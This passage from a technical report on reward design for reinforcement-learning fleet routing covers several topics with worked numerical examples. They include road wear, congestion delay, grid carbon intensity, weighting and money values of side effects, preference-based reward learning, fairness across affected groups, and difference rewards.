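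Suppose the 20,000 weekly passes in the four-road example are by robotaxis with 1.2 tonnes on each of two axles. By the fourth-power rule, they do about as much damage as eight passes of a single 10-tonne truck axle. The exponent is approximate and varies with the surface and the type of damage, but even with a third power, the week's traffic would equal only 69 truck-axle passes, which is very little for a main road. The weight of light robotaxis therefore probably causes few potholes. Gilbert's prediction that fleets will create potholes where their routes converge is more plausible for buses and delivery trucks. Penalizing every vehicle equally per pass would make robotaxis take detours to prevent damage they hardly cause.

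Automated vehicles might still wear roads differently, by repeating the same wheel path. Human drivers wander within the lane, which spreads the load across its width. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of problems in the field, warns that more precise steering could speed up rutting, and suggests reinforced surfaces for lanes that only automated vehicles use. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) gives some evidence that the paths do repeat. It found that lane-keeping systems in production cars tend to follow a fixed centring strategy. On bends they often drift outwards, by an amount that grows steadily with curvature, whereas human drivers steer slightly inwards.

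The lane-keeping study measured steering, not damage to the road surface, and the review describes faster rutting as a possibility. The fourth-power rule implies that repeatedly driving the same path should matter far more for automated trucks than for taxis. If the problem proves real, it is easy to fix, because software can vary a truck's position in the lane from trip to trip. But an agent can learn to do this only if the simulator divides each lane into narrow strips and tracks the wear on each. If the simulator keeps a single quality figure for the whole segment, a thousand trucks following the same path do no more simulated damage than a thousand spread across the lane.

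### Pavement models from infrastructure management

Researchers who plan road repairs have more realistic models of deterioration. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2024) simulates roads and bridges in Hampton Roads, Virginia. The simulator scores pavement from 0 to 100 for visible distress and keeps a separate index of roughness. The average score falls as the pavement ages, and falls faster on busier roads, at rates taken from a regression on about 5,000 observations in the state's records. The researchers added random variation and simulated a million histories to estimate how likely a road is to move from one of six condition grades to another.

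The simulator was made for agents that choose when to inspect and repair roads, and a routing agent can't use it unchanged. It represents traffic as one of five fixed levels, from heavy to light. Sending another thousand trucks down a street has no effect on its condition unless someone moves the street to a different level. Designers would have to replace the level with a running total of axle loads, then adjust the damage per axle until roads with ordinary traffic age as they do in the Virginia records.

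*InfraLib* (Thangeda, Ornik and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source framework that can represent many kinds of infrastructure, with random deterioration, paid inspections and limited budgets. It assumes that components deteriorate independently and that only the shared budget links them. This is reasonable for deciding which roofs to repair, but not for routing a fleet of trucks, because moving a truck off one street adds wear to another.

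Both projects treat the true condition of a road as hidden. In the Virginia simulator, an ordinary inspection has a standard error of about 8.5 points, while the "fair" grade spans only 11 points, from 50 to 60, so an inspection can have less than an even chance of reporting the right grade. If the reward function subtracted the change in score between two inspections, much of the penalty would be noise. This is another reason to penalise the modelled damage from each pass, and to use inspections of many streets over several years only to check the model.

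Operators could also collect the data themselves, since autonomous vehicles can monitor road conditions on a large scale, as Gilbert points out. But a fleet inspects only the streets it uses. If its vehicles wore out a street and then stopped using it, the street would keep its last recorded score, so the city needs its own inspections.

Repairs also delay traffic, and Saifullah and colleagues include that delay in the cost of each repair. If a reward function already has a congestion term covering roadworks, the designer should leave the delay out of the wear term to avoid counting it twice.

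### Delay compared with free flow

The usual measure of congestion is total delay, the extra time that all vehicles take compared with an empty road:

Total delay = Σ (Tᵢ − Tᵢ⁰)

Tᵢ is the time that vehicle i takes, and Tᵢ⁰ is the time it would take in free flow. The sum has to include human drivers as well as the fleet. (How much of the total a single vehicle causes is a separate calculation.)

To predict delay, an agent mainly needs to know how full each street is relative to its capacity. A widely used formula from the former US Bureau of Public Roads estimates travel time as T = T⁰(1 + 0.15x⁴), where T⁰ is the free-flow time and x is the flow divided by the capacity. If a street has a free-flow time of four minutes and a capacity of 1,000 vehicles an hour, each vehicle is delayed by 0.6 minutes at capacity, and the total delay is 600 minutes for each hour of traffic. With 1,500 vehicles,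 each is delayed by about three minutes and the total is more than 4,500 minutes, over seven times as much. An agent that observes only average speeds across the city would miss the few streets where this is about to happen. The formula also treats each street separately, so designers need a simulator to capture queues that block the junction behind them.

The definition of free-flow time affects which routes the agent chooses. Suppose the direct route takes 10 minutes when empty and 12 in traffic, and a detour takes 20 minutes and is always empty. If designers measure delay against the free-flow time of the route the vehicle took, the direct route has a delay of two minutes and the detour has none. The agent will then send everyone on the detour, making their trips eight minutes longer. Measuring delay against the fastest empty route between the same two points removes this incentive, because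 the detour then has a delay of 10 minutes.

The helpers in Helsinki avoided this problem by using total travel time. When the set of trips is fixed, total travel time and properly defined delay differ by a constant, so they rank policies in the same order. When people can cancel trips, the two measures can rank policies differently, and a fleet can improve either one by discouraging travel, as it can with the carbon measure. A similar loophole appears if the simulator records a trip only when it ends, because the total then omits vehicles still stuck in a jam at the end of the run and vehicles that could not get onto the network.

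Measuring congestion by counting vehicles gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one occupant, and leaves out pedestrians who wait longer to cross. Measuring each person's delay takes more data but reflects the harm more closely.

Delay is a poor substitute for a pollution measure. In experiments by Pardo-González and colleagues with no limit on payments to drivers, agents that minimised travel time cut the total by 16%. Agents that minimised emissions cut carbon dioxide by 9%, but total travel time seemed to rise above what it would have been without payments. A suitable mix of the two objectives reduced both travel time and emissions. Part of the conflict may come from the emission model, in which queuing cars emit nothing. Even so, a driver who takes a longer route to avoid a jam may save other people time but burn more fuel, so the reward function needs separate terms for delay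 and pollution.

### Carbon from the electricity grid

An electric fleet has no exhaust, but charging it causes carbon emissions at power stations. The amount depends on the hour, and there are two common ways to calculate it. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) defines average carbon intensity as the emissions per kilowatt-hour of all the plants supplying a region, weighted by each plant's output. Marginal carbon intensity is the emission rate of the plant that would raise its output to meet a little extra demand.

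These can recommend opposite charging times. The following two hours are invented, except that the rates for coal (820 grams per kilowatt-hour) and solar power (48 grams) are ones that Wiesner and Kao quote:

| | Hour A | Hour B |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 75% solar, 25% coal | All gas, at 450 g/kWh |
| Average intensity | 241 g/kWh | 450 g/kWh |
| Plant that meets extra demand | Coal | Gas |
| Marginal intensity | 820 g/kWh | 450 g/kWh |

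An agent that follows the average emission rate will charge in hour A. For 10 kilowatt-hours, it will record 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide instead of 4.5. But the solar panels are already producing all they can, so the coal plant supplies the extra power and emits 8.2 kilograms. Choosing hour A therefore increases emissions by 3.7 kilograms, although the agent records a saving of 2.1.

Marginal intensity is therefore the right quantity in principle for deciding when to charge, but nobody can observe it. Which plant responds to extra demand depends on markets, transmission limits and the decisions of many firms, so data companies estimate marginal intensity with statistical models that outsiders cannot verify. For this reason, *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), a study of shifting computing work in time, used average intensity instead, and noted that Google's scheduling system did the same. Wiesner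 and Kao report that Electricity Maps, a leading supplier of carbon data, has since stopped supporting marginal intensity. Marginal estimates are also harder to forecast. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two January days a week apart and found that average intensity followed a similar pattern on both, while marginal intensity varied significantly.

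Wiesner and Kao would replace marginal carbon intensity with excess power, the electricity that plants could supply but nobody is using. In their hypothetical grid, a coal plant that cannot slow down quickly produces too much between 3 and 8 a.m. High marginal intensity discourages charging in those hours, even though the surplus would otherwise be wasted. Excess power also measures how much the agent can use before another plant has to start. California's grid operator already publishes the power it curtails each hour, but many regions publish nothing similar.

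The quantity matters because a fleet can change the grid it is responding to. Ten thousand cars charging at 22 kilowatts each draw 220 megawatts, enough to bring another power station into use. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) argues that for loads of several megawatts, multiplying energy by a carbon signal cannot give the true effect, so researchers have to simulate how the electricity market would run its plants with and without the change. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (2025) also treats it as an open question whether shifting demand according to average carbon intensity lowers emissions.

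Current training environments mostly use the simpler calculation. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (Ou, Razzaque and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to manage 25 charging points at a workplace. Every 15 minutes, the simulator multiplies the energy drawn from the grid by the carbon intensity that the Irish grid operator recorded for that time. The agent observes forecasts of carbon intensity, and its reward also includes penalties for wasted renewable power and for drivers who leave without enough charge. Without the undercharging penalty, the agent could cut emissions by not charging the cars.

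With on-site wind turbines sized to supply half of the charging energy, emissions fell to about 24 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the researchers report reductions of up to 87% compared with uncontrolled charging. The carbon figures are averages across the mix of plants in use, so the result shows lower recorded emissions but not how much less fuel the power stations burned. The simulated batteries also charge and discharge without losing energy, so an agent that can send power back to the grid could cycle them without the waste that real batteries would add each time.

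Other environments differ in what the agent can observe. The building-control experiments in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalise energy use multiplied by carbon intensity. Two of the simulated buildings came without carbon data, so the researcher added figures for Greece in 2017, matching the place and year of the weather files, and included them in the agent's state. The dates need to match because the weather affects both the building and the output of wind and solar plants. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a data centre whose reward has a carbon term with a weight of 0.1, but its 24 observations include the price of electricity and not carbon intensity. If the grid's intensity changes from hour to hour, that agent has to estimate it from the price, the sunshine and the time of day, and would do badly in hours when coal is cheap.

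## Setting the weight of each side effect

Once designers can measure delay, pollution, carbon and road wear, they have to decide how much each counts against the others and against the operator's own goals. They usually multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature of what happened in a step, such as the minutes of delay a vehicle caused, and its weight w is negative for harms. The ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. If a minute of other people's delay has a weight of −3 and a kilogram of carbon dioxide has a weight of −2, the agent will emit up to 1.5 extra kilograms to spare others one minute. Doubling every weight doesn't change these rates or the best policy.

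A sum like this counts every unit of a feature equally, so ten drivers delayed by a minute each count as much as one driver delayed by ten minutes. Knox and colleagues show that equal weighting can be wrong even for something as simple as progress towards a destination. If a car earns reward for each part of the route it covers, a service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The researchers would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

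### A choice between two routes

Suppose a delivery van can take a street through the town centre or a ring road. All the figures here are invented.

| | Street | Ring road | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | $0.50 a minute |
| Delay to others | 8 vehicle-minutes | 2 vehicle-minutes | $0.30 a minute |
| Local pollution | $0.40 | $0.15 | Already in dollars |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.0 kg | 1.4 kg | $190 a tonne |
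| Road wear | $0.05 | $0.02 | Already in dollars |
| **Operator's cost** | **$6.00** | **$7.50** | |
| **Full cost** | **$9.04** | **$8.54** | |

The agent will take the street if its reward accounts only for the operator's time. If its reward is the negative of the full cost, it will take the ring road, which is 50 cents cheaper.

This result depends mainly on the price of other people's delay. If that delay is left out, the street costs $6.64 and the ring road about $7.94, a difference of $1.30. The street causes six more vehicle-minutes of delay, so the ring road is better only if each of those minutes is priced above about 21.6 cents. Even then, the street is better if the operator's own time is priced above about 67 cents a minute.

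The other prices hardly affect the choice here. The ring road remains the better route even if the designer sets the prices of pollution and road wear to zero. Taking it emits more carbon than taking the street, but the carbon price would have to exceed $1,450 a tonne to change the choice. A designer with a week to improve the estimates should therefore work on the price of delay. On a route past a hospital, or with a fleet of old diesel trucks, the same calculation might show that pollution matters more.

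### Units, ranges and discounting

A weight can only be interpreted together with the unit of the feature it multiplies. The carbon price of 190 is the largest number in the table, but it is a price per tonne and the routes differ by only 0.4 kilograms, so carbon changes the comparison by less than eight cents.

According to Knox and colleagues, a reward function published with the CARLA driving simulator adds one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore subtracts as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress, and driving fully onto the sidewalk subtracts 100,000 times as much as the wreck. A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. If the simulator measured damage by the momentum lost in the impact, a 1,500-kilogram car stopping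 dead from 10 metres per second would score 15,000, and the same weight would subtract 0.3 points.

The effective weight of a per-step penalty also depends on the length of the time step. One system in their survey subtracts 0.1 points at every step of a tenth of a second, or one point per second. If an engineer made the steps four times as long without changing the weights, the system would subtract only a quarter of a point per second, while the one-time penalty for a collision would stay the same.

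Designers often rescale features to run from 0 to 1, which makes each weight depend on the range they assume. If a trip in one district can cause at most 20 vehicle-minutes of delay, dividing by 20 and using a weight of $6 gives the 30 cents a minute in the example. If the operator keeps the $6 weight when it expands to a busier district with a maximum of 40, each minute is worth only 15 cents, and the van goes back to the street even though nobody has decided that delay matters less.

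Discounting can have the same effect. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair, because together they determine which outcomes rank higher. Suppose the simulator charged the van for others' delay a minute later than for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-second steps, the 30 cents would shrink to about 16, and the agent would choose the street.

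Economists discount much more slowly. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A5.4 Marginal External Costs* (2025) uses a rate that starts at 3.5% a year, so £1 of harm ten years from now counts as about 71 pence. Designers who take prices from such guidance should therefore charge the whole cost of a route when the agent chooses it, or set the discount factor close to 1. Otherwise the training algorithm's own discounting will change those prices.

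### Official money values

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome of driving in money, so that designers can add the outcomes without further weights. The score for a trip would be the expected change in net profit across everyone it affects. For outcomes without a market price, designers could estimate what people would pay to obtain or avoid them. The researchers were surprised at how many prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life, which is a way of pricing small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. (Whether deaths belong on the same scale as minutes at all is a separate question.)

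British guidance puts all four of this report's main side effects on one scale. In a worked example for London, the Department for Transport estimates what an extra kilometre of car travel will cost other people in 2030, in 2010 prices. Congestion costs 72.0 pence, greenhouse gases 2.6, local air pollution 0.7 and damage to the road 0.1. Accidents add 3.7 pence and noise 0.3. Congestion makes up about 90% of the total. The small figure for road damage fits the fourth-power rule.

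A routing agent should not use these averages directly. If every kilometre cost 79 pence, the agent would learn to drive fewer kilometres, but it would have no reason to prefer an empty road to a jammed one of the same length. It would also be charged for congestion even at three in the morning. The department publishes separate values by road type and traffic level, which are more useful. Better still, designers can follow the department's own method, which estimates how much one more vehicle delays everyone else on a road and multiplies that delay by a value of time. The department's congestion values already include the extra running costs of the delayed vehicles, so designers who use them should not charge for those costs again.

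The department urges caution about roads that are over capacity, because there is little evidence about how traffic behaves on them. The official values are therefore least reliable on the roads where a fleet could do the most harm.

American values of time are available per person. For passengers on public transport, the model used by California's transport department values time at $16.45 an hour, while federal guidance uses $21.80 for local trips (Caltrans, 2026). These values are about 27 and 36 cents a minute. With either one, the van in the example would take the ring road if each delayed vehicle carried one person. The federal guidance also doubles the value of time spent waiting.

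European designers can start with CE Delft's *Handbook on the external costs of transport* (2019), which gives total, average and marginal costs for accidents, air pollution, climate change, noise and congestion. The marginal figures suit a routing agent best because they measure the cost of one more vehicle. According to INFRAS's *External Costs* (2025), a research consortium is updating the handbook for the European Commission. The Government of the Netherlands' *Environmental Prices Handbook 2024* (2024) covers emissions of more than 3,000 pollutants across the EU.

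CE Delft's *Erratum Environmental Prices Handbook* (2025) corrects an official table that gave the price of PM10, a broad class of small particles, as the price of black carbon, or soot. A person might notice that the two prices were identical, but an agent would train on the wrong one. The handbook varies the price of particles with population density and the height of the source, so a kilogram from an exhaust pipe in a crowded street should not have the same price as a kilogram from a tall chimney. Officials revise all these values, so designers need to record which edition they used.

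Public agencies have one safeguard that a reward function lacks. In its slides for federal grant applicants, USDOT (2026) tells them to convert effects into money, compare benefits with costs, and then consider any benefits that they couldn't quantify. An official can take the loss of a street market into account at that last stage, but an agent can't.

### Tuning by the designer

Knox and colleagues found that designers in the driving research they surveyed usually set weights by trial and error, and they point out that this fits the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training. A designer typically tests many versions with short training runs, then trains the final version for longer. A pollution weight that seemed adequate for a half-trained agent may be too low for a better one that finds faster routes past homes.

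They accept tuning in two cases. Designers may tune temporary rewards that only help the agent to learn, provided they keep these separate from the real goal. They may also change the reward function when watching the agent has changed their view of what the task requires. If a trained fleet starts sending vans past a school, and the designers realise they forgot to include children's exposure, they should add it. But they should then look for a weight they can defend, because raising it until the vans avoid that school may only send them past another one.

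Designers can also train policies for a range of weights and choose the weights later. Knox and colleagues describe methods that estimate the best available policy for new weights without further training. A city could then compare how each setting affects travel times and exhaust before choosing one, which is easier than judging a weight of 0.4 in the abstract.

### Eight checks on a finished reward function

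Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for errors in a reward function, which apply however the weights were chosen. Failing any of the first five means the function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning. They applied the checks to their set of 19 driving papers and examined ten of them closely. All the papers date from 2021 or earlier, so the results describe the field's early practice.

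| Check | What to look for | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a style of driving instead of an outcome | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | Outcomes that people and the reward function rank in opposite order | 7 of 9 functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would reject | All 9 functions tolerated more risk than a drunk teenager poses |
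| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | No catastrophic cases |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that have no term | All 10 functions |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the agent drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or rule for ending a trip | 9 of 10 papers |

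An indifference point is the level of risk at which two choices have the same expected score. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0, and a crash loses 50. Driving and staying parked score the same when the car completes five trips for every crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To make driving worthwhile only when crashes are at least a million kilometres apart, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 points to about a million.

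Few people can tell whether −50 is a sensible penalty, but almost anyone can see that a crash every 55 kilometres is unacceptable. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions in the survey would have given driving a higher reward than not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver.

Designers can apply the same check to congestion. Suppose a shortcut always saves the van three minutes, worth $1.50, but sometimes blocks a junction and causes 100 vehicle-minutes of delay. At 30 cents per vehicle-minute, each blockage costs $30, so the agent gains from the shortcut as long as it blocks the junction on fewer than one trip in 20. If a traffic manager finds this rate intolerable, either the price of delay is too low or long blockages do harm that a count of minutes misses.

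One objection is that a heavy penalty can teach an agent to do nothing. A beginning driving agent crashes so often that staying parked is its best policy, so it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its proper value as the agent improves. The same method would work for a fleet that refuses all trips because of a high pollution penalty, and the final weights would still be the intended ones.

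To check for missing attributes, a designer can look for two trips that match in every feature the function counts but differ in something people care about, like the equally quick trips by Mill Street and School Street. Knox and colleagues compared each of the ten functions with their list of what a full measure of driving would cover. They admit the comparison was subjective because, for example, a penalty for acceleration partly covers fuel use. They found terms for travel time, collisions and progress most often.

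### Preferences and how to score agreement

Designers can infer the weights by asking people to compare outcomes, instead of looking up prices. In the two-route example, with the other prices fixed, anyone who prefers the ring road must value others' delay at more than 21.6 cents a minute. Asking about a second pair of trips, with a break-even point of 40 cents, would narrow the estimate further. Each answer rules out some sets of weights, and the best question is one whose answer depends on which remaining set is correct.

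People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes each answer a matter of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two outcomes have equal scores, people choose each half the time. If one scores two points more than the other, they choose it about 88% of the time. A fitting procedure finds the weights that make the recorded answers most likely.

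The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, measures how well a reward function's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's:

Coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

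Suppose the same driving example has a fourth option, a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%. It averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, while a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That seems high, given that the one disagreement is about whether to put a dangerous car on the road. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so designers should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

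Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose reward functions for a small simulated task. When they could see the coefficient, they chose functions that trained good policies 41% more often. The study was small, but the method suits social side effects because it requires only people's rankings, not a "correct" reward function.

### Reward functions from imagined outcomes

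Before people can judge a fleet's real trajectories, someone has to produce them, including the bad ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that avoids this by comparing imagined outcomes.

EARS begins with a scripted conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list goals that people might have, discard those that can't be measured from the agent's observations, and write a short program to compute a feature for each remaining goal. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a full run. For a pandemic, the features might be the share of people critically ill, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.

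The method then makes imagined outcomes by drawing random values from those ranges, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. EARS picks the pair whose ranking varies most across the current estimates of the weights, collects a preference, updates the estimates and repeats. It learns the reward function without running the simulator.

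The researchers tested EARS on setting pandemic rules, giving insulin to people with diabetes, and controlling automated vehicles on a highway. For each task, they tried to recover the rankings of two "ground-truth" reward functions from earlier research. They scored the results with the trajectory alignment coefficient on 500 simulated trajectories and averaged three complete runs.

The main baseline was a language model that simply wrote a reward function. It received either no description of the goals, a realistic description like one a careful person might write, or a very detailed description based on the ground-truth function's code. The detailed pandemic description gave the exchange rates, such as how many critical cases count as much as the strictest lockdown.

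When the ground-truth functions supplied 2,000 slightly noisy preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic functions, 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin functions, and 0.90 on the highway function that rewards only average speed. Without the conversation, and with raw observations as features, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Two other baselines learned from real trajectories. EARS needed far fewer preferences than one and generally matched or beat the other.

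These scores may somewhat overstate performance because the researchers fitted a version of each ground-truth function to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. They needed these versions, which worked on the new features, to judge imagined outcomes.

A second test did not have this problem. A language model read a description of the goals and chose between the imagined outcomes itself, by majority vote over three attempts. These are some of the scores:

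| Ground-truth function | Prompting, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, balancing illness against strict or changing rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, focused on health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, focused on cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

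EARS was most useful where prompting did badly, as in the health-focused insulin task. Its advantage did not extend to the other highway function, which balances the speed of all vehicles against safe gaps and gentle acceleration. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.20 and prompting scored 0.17. With the realistic description, prompting scored 0.27 and EARS did worse. Of the six functions, this one is closest to a fleet designer's problem because it counts other drivers' speed, but none of the six includes exhaust, carbon or road wear.

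All of these tests used simulated preferences or language models in place of human stakeholders, and a language model also wrote the "realistic" descriptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to reason about impossible outcomes, such as a crosstown trip with no delay and no exhaust. The workload is also an obstacle, since 2,000 comparisons at 20 seconds each would take one person more than 11 hours. A hundred people could answer 20 questions each, but the fit would then blend their conflicting preferences into one set of weights.

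### Whose valuations count

Who sits on such a panel can determine the result. Suppose drivers value a minute of others' delay at 40 cents, everyone else values it at 10 cents, and the designer uses the average. If 40% of the panel are drivers, the price is 22 cents and the van takes the ring road. If 30% are drivers, the price is 19 cents and the van takes the street. Neither panel made a mistake, so the designer has to justify how the panel was chosen.

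Money values leave less room for this, because a public body sets them for everyone, but they can depend on income, since richer people can pay more to avoid harm. The Department for Transport increases its values for accidents, air pollution and noise over time in line with national income per person, because people become willing to pay more. If designers also varied the values with each neighbourhood's income, clean air would have a higher price on rich streets, and the fleet would learn to drive through poor ones. Using the same price per person exposed everywhere prevents this.

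A separate reward function for each region, an option that Knox and colleagues raise, would handle disagreement between cities. It would not settle conflicts between people on neighbouring streets, whose gains and losses disappear into the total. In the two-route example, the 50-cent advantage of the ring road combines these changes on each trip:

| Who is affected | Change when the van takes the ring road |
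|---|---|
| Operator | Loses $1.50 |
| Drivers on the street | Gain $2.40 |
| Drivers on the ring road | Lose $0.60 |
| Residents near the street | Gain $0.40 |
| Residents near the ring road | Lose $0.15 |
| People affected by climate change | Lose $0.08 |
| Public body that repairs the roads | Gains $0.03 |

With 1,000 such trips a day, residents near the ring road bear $150 of harm a day, and nobody compensates them. The agent would change its route only if the reward function weighted harm to them more than four times as heavily as harm to residents near the street.

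Geography can concentrate harm in the same way. EUSALP's *Study on the external costs generated by transport in the alpine corridors* describes how mountains channel traffic through narrow valleys, where terrain and weather worsen the effects of pollution and noise. An average European price would understate the harm to people who live there. A designer can correct the price, but should also publish the gains and losses for each group, and could calculate a separate alignment coefficient for each. If a reward function scores 0.9 with drivers and 0.2 with valley residents, reporting only the average of 0.55 would hide the low score for residents.

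## Charging each agent for the congestion it causes

In the two-route example, the van delayed other drivers by eight vehicle-minutes on the street and two on the ring road. Traffic sensors can't measure such delays, because each figure compares the traffic that occurred with the traffic that would have occurred without the van. A designer could instead penalise every vehicle for the total delay in the city, which is easier to measure, but a single vehicle learns very little from that penalty.

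### Why total delay teaches so little

Suppose one of the van's two routes adds four minutes more to the city's total delay than the other. A thousand other vehicles are also trying out routes, and each one's delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of five minutes. If these variations are independent, the total delay has a standard deviation of about 158 minutes. The van would have to drive each route for about 12,500 days, or 68 years of daily trips for both routes together, before the four-minute difference reached twice its standard error. A simulator can run that many days, but the other vehicles change their habits as they learn, so data from the early days soon becomes outdated.

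Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, found this problem among 1,000 simulated drivers choosing between nine departure times. Drivers rewarded with the overall score reached 63–68% of the best possible result, hardly better than the 62–64% from choosing at random. Drivers with purely personal rewards reached 48–72%. In one experiment they improved for about 70 rounds and then crowded into the most popular times. Drivers rewarded for their own contribution to the overall score reached 93–96%.

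### Marginal cost and difference rewards

A vehicle's marginal cost is the extra travel time that its presence imposes on everyone else. To find it, designers simulate a day of traffic, then remove the vehicle and simulate the day again with all the others on the same routes. They add up the changes in the other trips:

mᵢ = Σ (eⱼ with vehicle i − eⱼ without vehicle i)

Here eⱼ is the travel time of vehicle j, and the sum covers every vehicle except i. The reward then combines the vehicle's own travel time with this charge:

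rᵢ = −eᵢ − β mᵢ

The weight β sets how much a minute of other people's delay counts relative to a minute of the vehicle's own time. At β = 0 the vehicle considers only its own time, and at β = 1 it counts both equally. The van prices its own minute at 50 cents and someone else's at 30 cents, so its β is 0.6.

With β = 1, this is an example of a difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced in 1999:

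Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

G is any score for the whole system, such as minus the total travel time. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a version of Dᵢ the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. They also give a short proof that any action by agent i that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount, because the second term doesn't depend on what agent i does.

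A penalty on total delay also encourages each vehicle to reduce congestion, but the difference reward is less noisy because most of the variation from other vehicles appears in both runs and cancels out. This works only if the two runs share the same random events. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of eight firefighting units, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger when the rerun used fresh random draws for the spread of the fire. In nearly half of the samples with fresh draws, fighting the fire appeared to make it worse, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

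The same study isolated the effect of the reward by keeping the learning algorithm fixed. With a shared team reward, the units ended with a burn score of 26.6%, a measure of how long the fire burned across the map. With difference rewards, the score was 20.9%, and it was lower in all eight pairs of training runs. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) found that difference rewards led 50 agents to the best arrangement on a small road network, while selfish and shared rewards did not.

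A difference reward also reproduces any unfairness in the system score. In another problem that Rădulescu and colleagues tested, 100 agents choose among six sections of a beach, each with room for six people. The highest total score comes from putting six people on each of five sections and the other 70 on the last one, where they get almost no enjoyment. Difference rewards were among the best methods at reaching this total.

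### A thousand drivers and two roads

To see what the weight does, suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes 20 minutes and a narrow road that takes n/50 minutes when n drivers use it. Selfish drivers keep joining the narrow road as long as it takes less than 20 minutes, so all 1,000 end up on it. Each trip then takes 20 minutes, for a total of 20,000 minutes.

If n drivers take the narrow road, the total travel time is 20(1,000 − n) + n²/50 minutes. This is lowest when n is 500. The narrow road then takes 10 minutes, and the total is 15,000 minutes.

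Each driver on the narrow road adds one-fiftieth of a minute to the trips of about n others, so her marginal cost is n/50 minutes. Nobody delays anyone on the wide road. With the charge, drivers stop joining the narrow road when

(1 + β) n/50 = 20, or n = 1,000/(1 + β)

| β | Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 909 | 18.2 | 18,347 |
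| 0.5 | 667 | 13.3 | 15,556 |
| 1 | 500 | 10.0 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 333 | 6.7 | 15,556 |
| 10 | 91 | 1.8 | 18,347 |

Too much weight can also waste time. With β = 2, a third of the drivers have a nearly empty road while the rest spend 20 minutes on the other one. In this network, a weight ten times too high wastes exactly as much time as one ten times too low.

At the best split, nobody's trip is longer than it was under selfish routing, but 500 drivers spend 20 minutes on a trip that takes the others 10. Any of them could save almost 10 minutes by switching. An automated vehicle won't switch, because its reward also counts the total of 10 minutes that switching would add to the others' trips. A person has no such reason to stay on the wide road unless a government charges a toll on the narrow one. Tumer and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has the same weakness, because a driver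 can gain by ignoring the software's advice.

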